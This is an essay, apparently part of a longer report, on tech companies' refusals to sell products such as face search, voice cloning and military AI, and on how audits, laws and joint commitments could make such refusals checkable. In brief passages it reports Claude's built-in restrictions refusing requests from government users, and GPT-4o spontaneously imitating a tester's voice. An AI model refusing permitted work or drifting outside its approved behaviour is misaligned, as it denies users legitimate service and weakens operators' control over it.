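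IBM's secret was also hard to detect. The company had designed a cipher to resist the attack, so the evidence was public for years, but people could recognize it only after discovering the attack themselves. The American physicists left a gap in the literature, and they would have hidden their secret better by publishing harmless work on fission at the usual rate. Anthropic and OpenAI can't hide as well as either group, because protecting the public requires a very large number of organizations to replace their encryption, and anyone can watch which parts they replace first.

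## Refusing a product or a customer: face recognition, voice cloning and weapons

A lab that keeps a method secret hopes nobody else will think to look for it, but when a company publicly declines to sell a product, competitors learn that the product works and that they have one fewer rival. Several such refusals are now old enough to judge. In some cases the company withheld a capability from everyone, and in others it sold the capability but prohibited certain uses, which protects people only if customers follow the terms or the company can enforce them.

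### Face recognition

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. Two pictures of the same person produce similar faceprints. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's faceprint, while a face search engine compares a stranger's face with millions of faceprints, each linked to the web page where the picture appeared. The software is much the same, but the search engine's database lets someone identify a stranger.

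Google built a face search system and decided not to release it. The Star Tribune reported that Eric Schmidt, then the company's executive chairman, told a Minnesota audience that the system could photograph a room and identify the people in it. It had a 50% chance of recognizing someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, by Consumer Watchdog, quotes him saying in May 2011 that this was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

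Schmidt said people could use face recognition in a "very bad way". He also feared that popularizing it would lead governments to pass sweeping laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011). Google had also embarrassed itself in 2010 by launching Buzz, a social network that published lists of the people its users emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* links the company's caution about face recognition to the controversy over Buzz. These motives all favored holding back, so the case shows little about what Google would have done if they had conflicted.

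Others soon demonstrated face recognition too. In August 2011 Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy researcher who later withdrew from Google's AI council, reported that his team at Carnegie Mellon University had photographed student volunteers and identified about a third of them from Facebook pictures. The team used software from a company that Google had just bought.

Even so, a well-known public face search did not appear for nearly five years. FindFace, which opened in Russia in 2016, let people look up strangers on the country's largest social network. Google's refusal probably explains only part of this delay, because the technology was still weak in 2011. In 2014, Facebook's researchers published a system that matched faces about as well as people do.

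PimEyes, which started in Poland in 2017, sells face searches of the open web to anyone who pays. Clearview AI, an American company founded the same year, sells them mainly to police. When the *New York Times* revealed its business in January 2020, Clearview had collected about 3 billion photos from sites including Facebook and YouTube, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it. Facebook and Google had declined to build such a search engine, but Clearview was able to build one partly from photos already published on their sites. Both companies told it to stop.

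Google made a second refusal in December 2018, when it said its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition before working through "important technology and policy questions". It later made an exception for approved media companies that wanted to identify celebrities. Google has apparently never lifted the wider restriction, and it didn't say what would count as an answer to those questions. Amazon, which was already selling face recognition to police, stopped in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Microsoft said then that it would not sell the technology to US police without a national law, while Clearview continued to sell its own.

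Meta gave up more than Google because it withdrew a feature that people were using. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched on the system that suggested names for faces in photos. In November 2021 Meta shut it down and said it would delete over a billion faceprints. It kept the underlying software and did not rule out narrow uses. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' faces and to help people recover stolen accounts.

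These uses fit what Meta had said in 2021, but its next plan did not. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was considering a feature for its smart glasses, called Name Tag internally, that would identify people the wearer looked at. Meta said it was still weighing its options. Two Harvard students had already shown in 2024 that the glasses could identify strangers when connected to PimEyes.

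In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that inferred emotions from facial expressions, and it gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It said that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and that people in different cultures and situations express them differently. Microsoft dropped the feature partly because it doubted that the feature worked well, so this case is weaker evidence that a company will give up something valuable.

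Amazon kept selling a similar function. The ability also returned in general-purpose models that nobody had designed for it. In May 2024 an OpenAI employee showed his face to GPT-4o during a demonstration and asked what he was feeling, and the model replied that he looked happy. A company can fairly easily remove one feature from a face recognition service, but to stop a model that can discuss any picture from judging emotions, it has to forbid that use or train the model to refuse.

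### What biometric privacy law added

Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get written consent before collecting faceprints or voiceprints. Unlike many privacy laws, which leave enforcement to officials, it lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company that negligently collects the faceprints of a million Illinois residents without consent could owe $1 billion.

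Facebook settled an Illinois class action over its photo tagging for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement about eight months before Meta announced it would shut the feature down. Meta attributed its decision to public concern and unclear regulation, but the lawsuit very likely mattered too, since the feature earned little directly and each faceprint could lead to a legal claim.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same law, and in 2022 the company settled by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. Clearview couldn't afford to pay everyone whose face it had collected, so a class settlement that a judge approved in 2025 gave them a 23% stake in the company instead. The stake was worth about $52 million at the time, and they will get more money if Clearview does well.

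European regulators have fined Clearview more than €90 million in total but have struggled to collect, and the company says they have no authority over it. PimEyes has moved its legal home between countries, which makes it hard to sue. Liability therefore restrains a rich company with many other products much more than a small one that sells nothing else. Even so, liability did limit who can buy from Clearview, which no large company's refusal had achieved.

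### Voice cloning

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that its Voice Engine model could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It let only a small group of partners use the model, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. One partner, a hospital group, had recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using a video she had made for school. OpenAI said it would consult widely before deciding whether and how to release the tool at scale.

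ElevenLabs, a startup, had opened a voice cloning service to the public 14 months before OpenAI announced that it was holding back its own. Within days of the ElevenLabs launch, users had made fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Researchers traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. By withholding its product, OpenAI could prevent people from using it in such schemes, but could do little to keep cloned voices out of the election.

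OpenAI's announcement may have been more useful as a warning, because it advised banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That was good advice no matter which company sold the cloning software.

The company also kept selling speech in a fixed set of voices, produced with the same technology. It had therefore refused only a use of the model, and keeping to that refusal took continuing work. In August 2024 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o had spontaneously started imitating the tester's voice during testing. OpenAI had added a system that stops the model if it drifts from the approved voices.

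By the end of 2025, about 21 months after the announcement, OpenAI was offering custom voices to approved business customers, who had to upload a recording of the speaker giving consent. This was a cautious way to end the refusal. Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products in early 2025 and found that four had no meaningful way to stop someone cloning a voice without permission. But OpenAI had promised only to make an informed decision, which gives no standard for judging whether it waited long enough. It also gave up potential revenue by waiting. Investors valued ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, at $3.3 billion in January 2025, though cloning is only part of its business.

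### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive stating their view that Google "should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*). About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

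Google's pledge was about what it would build, but it mostly affected which customers the company would serve. The same image recognition could find a vehicle in drone footage or in a holiday photo. Google kept the technology and said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Palantir, a data analysis company, later took over much of Maven.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months, explaining that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google had never set a condition for ending the pledge. Like Anthropic's promise to pause, it ended because the company changed its mind.

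In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, signed a letter objecting to the deal. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June after months of trying to change the deal from inside the company. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

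Google kept the deal. In May, some of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan traces to the removal of the pledge. The company declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Unlike a petition, a union could give staff a lasting way to bargain over military work, but as of August the two sides were still arguing about which employees it would represent.

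### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a close relationship with the military before its own dispute. The Pentagon had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

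That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful.

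Both limits restricted how the Pentagon could use Claude. Claude can sort through data about Americans as well as any other data, and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from asking it to. The company also could not see what military users typed, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had ignored the terms. The refusal therefore depended on government lawyers taking the contract seriously.

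#### The government's case

The government mainly argues that Anthropic, which nobody elected, should not set rules for the military. Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the president who commands it. On this view, a supplier that adds its own rules through a contract gains some control over national defense without answering to the public for it.

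Its other argument is that, in practice, a commander needs to know a tool will work when it matters. At a hearing in May 2026, a government lawyer said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and might have built limits into its software that officials didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military would have to call the company for real-time permission if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

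Anthropic answered that it can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

The worry about hidden limits is easier to understand than the complaint about written ones, because an officer can read a contract before a mission but may not learn that a model has been trained to refuse something until it refuses. This makes a lab that limits military use only by contract easier to work with, though its limits are also easier to break.

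#### The response

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

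Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

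The two sides nearly settled anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "we are very close here".

#### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and so far the company has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The judge also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its models. The ruling covered the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

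In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by 2 votes to 1. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that weighing such risks is a job for the president and the defense secretary.

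The rulings partly conflict over why the government acted and whether it acted fairly. Under all of them, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. The strongest parts of the Pentagon's case support this, and Anthropic never disputed it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. How much further the government can go against a company that refuses it is still contested.

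On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California decision.

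#### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, more than a month after its own deadline. Citing the BBC, 吳 (2026) reports in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* that officials had moved about 90% of classified work off Claude by September, but it was so deeply built into some systems that the military used it in operations against Iran until shortly before the October cutoff. One of those systems was Palantir's version of Maven, the program Google's staff had rejected eight years earlier.

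Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief said the switch had not hampered operations. Palantir sells the system and has reason to say so. Still, the military never went without a frontier model, since it kept Claude until the replacements were ready. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed deals for classified use. Those companies have left the decision about using their models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons largely to the law, though the deals don't show that anyone has used them for either.

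Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic. White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos in April, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September.

### How long the refusals lasted

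| Date | What the company refused | How long it lasted | What ended it | Who supplied it instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Google: public face search | 15 years so far | Nothing yet | FindFace, PimEyes, Clearview AI |
| June 2018 | Google: AI for weapons and some surveillance | 6 years 8 months | Google cited global competition | Palantir, on Maven |
| December 2018 | Google: general-purpose face recognition service | 8 years so far, except for celebrities | Nothing yet | Amazon, Clearview AI |
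| November 2021 | Meta: naming faces in photos | Nearly 3 years before a narrow return | Scams using celebrities' faces | PimEyes, for identifying strangers |
| June 2022 | Microsoft: inferring emotions from faces | 4 years so far as a separate feature | Nothing yet | Amazon, general-purpose models |
| March 2024 | OpenAI: public voice cloning | About 21 months, then restricted sales | OpenAI began selling to approved customers | ElevenLabs, 14 months earlier |
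| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic: dropping two limits on military use | Over a year so far | Nothing yet | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others |

In every row, someone else supplied the same thing or a close substitute, as the replaceability argument predicts. But the table can't show how widely people would have used face search if Google had put it in every phone in 2011. PimEyes is a niche service, and a refusal by a company with billions of users may limit how common a technology becomes even after others sell it.

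### Which pressures mattered most

Legal liability has the best record of stopping large companies from selling a product. Texas, which has its own biometric law, won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over photo tagging, three years after Meta had shut the feature down. In 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including some about faces and voices. These sums give both companies a reason to stay out of face search even if their leadership changes. No comparable liability applies to military AI, where the government is the customer and has asked for fewer limits.

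Reputational pressure acts fastest after a scandal and then fades. Google was cautious about face recognition within months of the Buzz row. A company can also wait to launch until it expects critics to be distracted. The *New York Times* report on the glasses described an internal Meta document from 2025 that suggested launching the feature when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns.

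Staff pressure was decisive at Google in 2018 but failed in 2026. About 3.5% of the company's roughly 85,000 employees signed the 2018 letter against Maven, while about 0.3% of roughly 190,000 signed the 2026 letter. In 2026 Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, its competitors had signed similar deals, and it no longer had a written pledge that staff could cite. The employees were still scarce and expensive to replace, but those who left gave up their influence over the contract.

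These companies have rarely had to give up much revenue. According to leaked emails, Google's part in Maven was worth $15 million at first, and executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Later in 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have been giving up much. Meta's tagging feature and Microsoft's emotion software were small parts of very large businesses.

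Anthropic risked far more because the government threatened more than its contract. The contract was worth up to $100 million a year, but the company expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, at least twenty times as much, if the full ban stood. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

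The California court suspended the ban within a month, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept refusing under the full ban. Anthropic may also have gained from the publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order. Still, Anthropic's refusal faced a harder test than any other in the table. The company refused when it expected refusing to be very expensive, and it has kept both limits despite losing its largest military customer.

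Whether other companies will follow depends partly on the courts. Trade groups for government contractors told the California judge that their members feared the same treatment. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that ruling stands, before signing its first contract, a company that wants to limit military use will have to decide whether it can afford to lose more than that contract.

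## Making a refusal checkable and shared: audits, laws and joint commitments

The public knows a lot about Anthropic's refusal because the Pentagon objected and both sides had to put evidence before a court. Most refusals upset nobody outside the lab, so they don't get investigated. Anyone can test a model once a lab releases it, but when a lab says it has declined to build something, outsiders can't tell whether it did decline, tried and failed, never had the idea, or built the thing in secret.

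### Evidence of something that did not happen

A lab can let outsiders inspect enough of its work that they would probably find out if it pursued a capability it had pledged not to build, though it can hardly prove that it kept the pledge.

Published risk reports are a first step toward making a refusal checkable. Anthropic has promised to use its reports to describe notable changes in its safety practices, review decisions made between reports to let staff use risky models, and disclose every redaction. A careful reader can therefore notice when a practice has lapsed. But the reports cover existing models, so readers can't expect them to include a project that the lab rejected at the idea stage or one that it is hiding.

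When Anthropic's policy requires a full external review, outside reviewers see more of the report than the public does, with only legally required redactions. They have 30 days to comment publicly, and they judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. This helps with the problem METR ran into, where readers could not see the most informative evidence. Still, Anthropic promises reviewers only a document it wrote and some answers to their questions, not free access to its records. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures. That review could confirm that a promised delay took place, but not that the delay was long enough.

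Training records are better evidence, at least for large projects. Suppose Northgate, the invented lab, promises not to train a stronger author-identifying model for a year. It owns 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. An auditor finds that logged jobs account for 6.9 million and maintenance for 200,000, leaving 100,000 unexplained. If the forbidden model needs 1 million chip-hours, Northgate could not have trained it that month, though it could have spread the work over ten months. A retraining job that needs a few hundred chip-hours would go unnoticed among the unexplained hours, and restoring an excluded ability can take that little compute, as the protein models showed. The auditor also has to check that the logs are accurate and that Northgate has not rented chips elsewhere.

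Even a lab's honest records can omit problems the lab hasn't noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor relying on OpenAI's own account of those runs would have missed it too.

Employees may know about a breach that no document mentions, and the more of them who know, the harder it is to hide. They need protection if they are to report it, however. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to staff who report violations of its policy, but an employer's promise is least reliable when the report would embarrass the employer.

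Governments can test finished models, and several companies agreed in May 2026 to share theirs with the US government, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. That summer, officials drafted a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to show it only to participating companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, because a lab could train its model to pass them. But if the rules are secret too, outsiders cannot tell what a company had to do or whether it did it.

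### How companies have scored on their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed it had kept its promise.

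The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them. The yes-or-no scoring also treats token and serious efforts alike. The bigger problem for judging refusals is that none of the eight commitments involved declining to build something, so a company could score 100% without ruling out any capability.

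At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, which was the part of the Seoul promise that mattered most for refusals.

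SaferAI graded the labs' written frameworks, which may not match how the labs behave. Its criteria may also be too demanding for a field that cannot yet estimate its risks the way aviation can. Its results are already out of date, because Anthropic has since dropped its pause commitment and OpenAI has begun rewriting its framework.

### What the law adds

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all take this approach.

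| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the law behind it has carried fines since August 2026 |
| **What a large developer discloses** | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases |
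| **Whether it may weaken its policy** | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it explains the change to the AI Office and still keeps risks acceptable |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe, while a $1 million fine in California would equal less than 15 minutes of its sales.

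Most importantly, SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must also send the state regular, nonpublic summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

None of this stops a company from changing its mind. SB 53 would have let Anthropic withdraw its pause commitment by publishing the new text with an explanation, which is roughly what it did. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was removed in negotiations with the governor. The EU code comes closest to requiring refusals. Its signatories agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, though they judge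 that themselves, at least initially.

The laws may also have encouraged companies to separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI (2026) put its legal duties in the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. Its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law and contains the requirement to halt development of a "Critical" model. Anthropic also handles SB 53 compliance in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises to delay. An official enforcing SB 53 would start with the compliance document.

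In that document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first reduces them. California could in principle enforce this commitment, but it would have to argue with OpenAI about what "acceptable" means. A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI answered that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

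#### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may show whether ordinary consumer law makes AI companies' safety statements binding. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. In October the FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. A source told Axios that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny (2026), in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*.

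The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deception, meaning a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Since the 1990s, it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could treat a broken safety policy the same way. If Northgate advertises that its model has never trained on private letters when it has, that is a false statement of fact. A promise such as "We will pause if the model becomes dangerous" is harder to challenge, because a company may honestly intend to pause and later change its mind, and a vague claim such as "We take safety seriously" is nearly impossible to disprove.

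The law holds companies most firmly to specific promises, which gives their lawyers a reason to make promises vague. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Securities law may be stricter for companies that are selling shares, since investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. That may be one reason Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its automated-research threshold.

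### Turning one lab's restraint into a rule for all

More than 1,200 AI employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers within a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. That could mean anything from a short delay to a long halt.

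Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further that September. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki doubted labs could keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce the labs' voluntary commitments. Pachocki published these views three days after OpenAI released Astra, so OpenAI was asking for a rule while still competing without one. That is consistent if he believes that stopping alone achieves little, but it doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything until the rule exists.

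Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations outline part of such a rule. Third parties would decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. At the highest level, the protections would have to work even against malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive. Anthropic also points out that a shared rule would make safety easier. A lab must now protect its models from theft by anyone who might use them recklessly, but it would no longer need to treat its rivals as threats if they followed the same safety rules.

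*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 GovAI proposal, describes how labs could halt work together. When one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that lab pauses related work and tells the others, which pause too. They resume only once they have adequate precautions. The labs could do this voluntarily, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any model fails, or a law could require them to pause.

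The White House has chosen a milder approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets no dates and, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), has fewer than 400 words.

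In December the companies agreed to some commitments, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. This improves on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check anything. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will write the standards that the auditors apply. An auditor can check that a lab has kept to a refusal only if the lab has written the refusal down.

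Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that audits must be independent and mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now in Congress that would move toward such audits. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check models.
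- The MONITOR Act also relies on such organizations, but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even staff could use them widely. It is the only one of the three that could directly slow development, by making companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building models.

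The SAFE AI Act would go furthest toward making restraint a shared rule, but apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028. The bill has one Republican supporter so far.

Federal law could also weaken what the states have done. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that blocking state laws made it harmful overall. The three December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

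### Objections to joint restraint

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to a joint commitment. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement among AI labs to delay their models could face the same objection. Hiring a common auditor might not help if a court treated the auditor as a go-between. However, companies may lobby together for a law and can safely obey it, so they have good reason to prefer legislation to a pact.

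A national rule does not bind foreign labs, so if only American companies slowed down, a foreign lab would eventually take the lead. The July statement called for an international effort for this reason. The catch-up estimate that Carlsmith cites suggests that a domestic rule could still gain some time if the American lead is large.

Joint rules can also protect the companies that help write them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the government's secret framework. The design of a limit also affects whether smaller labs can catch up. If every lab may double its computing power each year, one with 100,000 chips grows to 200,000 while one with 40,000 grows to 80,000, and the smaller lab never catches up. A fixed ceiling of 100,000 would let it catch up but would stop the leader from growing. Most proposals try to spare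 small developers paperwork, which doesn't address this problem.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is Carlsmith's point that inspectors can find data centers much more easily than they can find better algorithms. By Anthropic's measure, a lab that makes its methods three times as efficient without adding computing power has made as much progress as one that triples its computing power. Limiting capabilities directly would cover both cases, but somebody would have to measure those capabilities, and the dispute over whether Anthropic's acceleration was 1.97 or 2 shows that such measurements can be disputed. Evaluators working inside the labs would at least see new methods early.

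### How to judge a claimed refusal

Anyone assessing a refusal can ask for the following items. The lab can show a regulator or an outside reviewer any item it cannot safely publish.

1. The original statement, with its date. It should say exactly what the lab will not do and what would end the refusal.
2. Evidence that the capability was in reach, such as test results, a project plan or an equivalent from another lab.
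3. The record of the decision, including who made it, who disagreed and what the lab expected to lose.
4. The records that would reveal a breach. For an unbuilt model these are computing logs, for data exclusion the list of training data, for restricted access the list of users, and for a banned use the contract.
5. A report from a reviewer who saw unredacted evidence, could publish criticism and did not depend on the lab for income.
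6. Every later change to the policy, with the reasons and the date on which the lab first wanted to do what the old version prohibited.

A refusal may be hollow if it ends on a condition that only the lab can judge, such as being "confident". It may also be hollow if it covers public release but lets staff use the capability, if the lab sells nearly the same function under another name, or if the refusal lapses as soon as a competitor does something similar. Another warning sign is that nobody at the lab can say what the lab gave up by refusing. An announcement just before a share sale or a congressional hearing also deserves some suspicion, though labs sometimes do the right thing at a convenient moment.

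A refusal can be sincere even if it is poorly documented. Google shelved its face search in 2011 without publishing an outside review or a condition for reversing the decision, and the decision has lasted 15 years.
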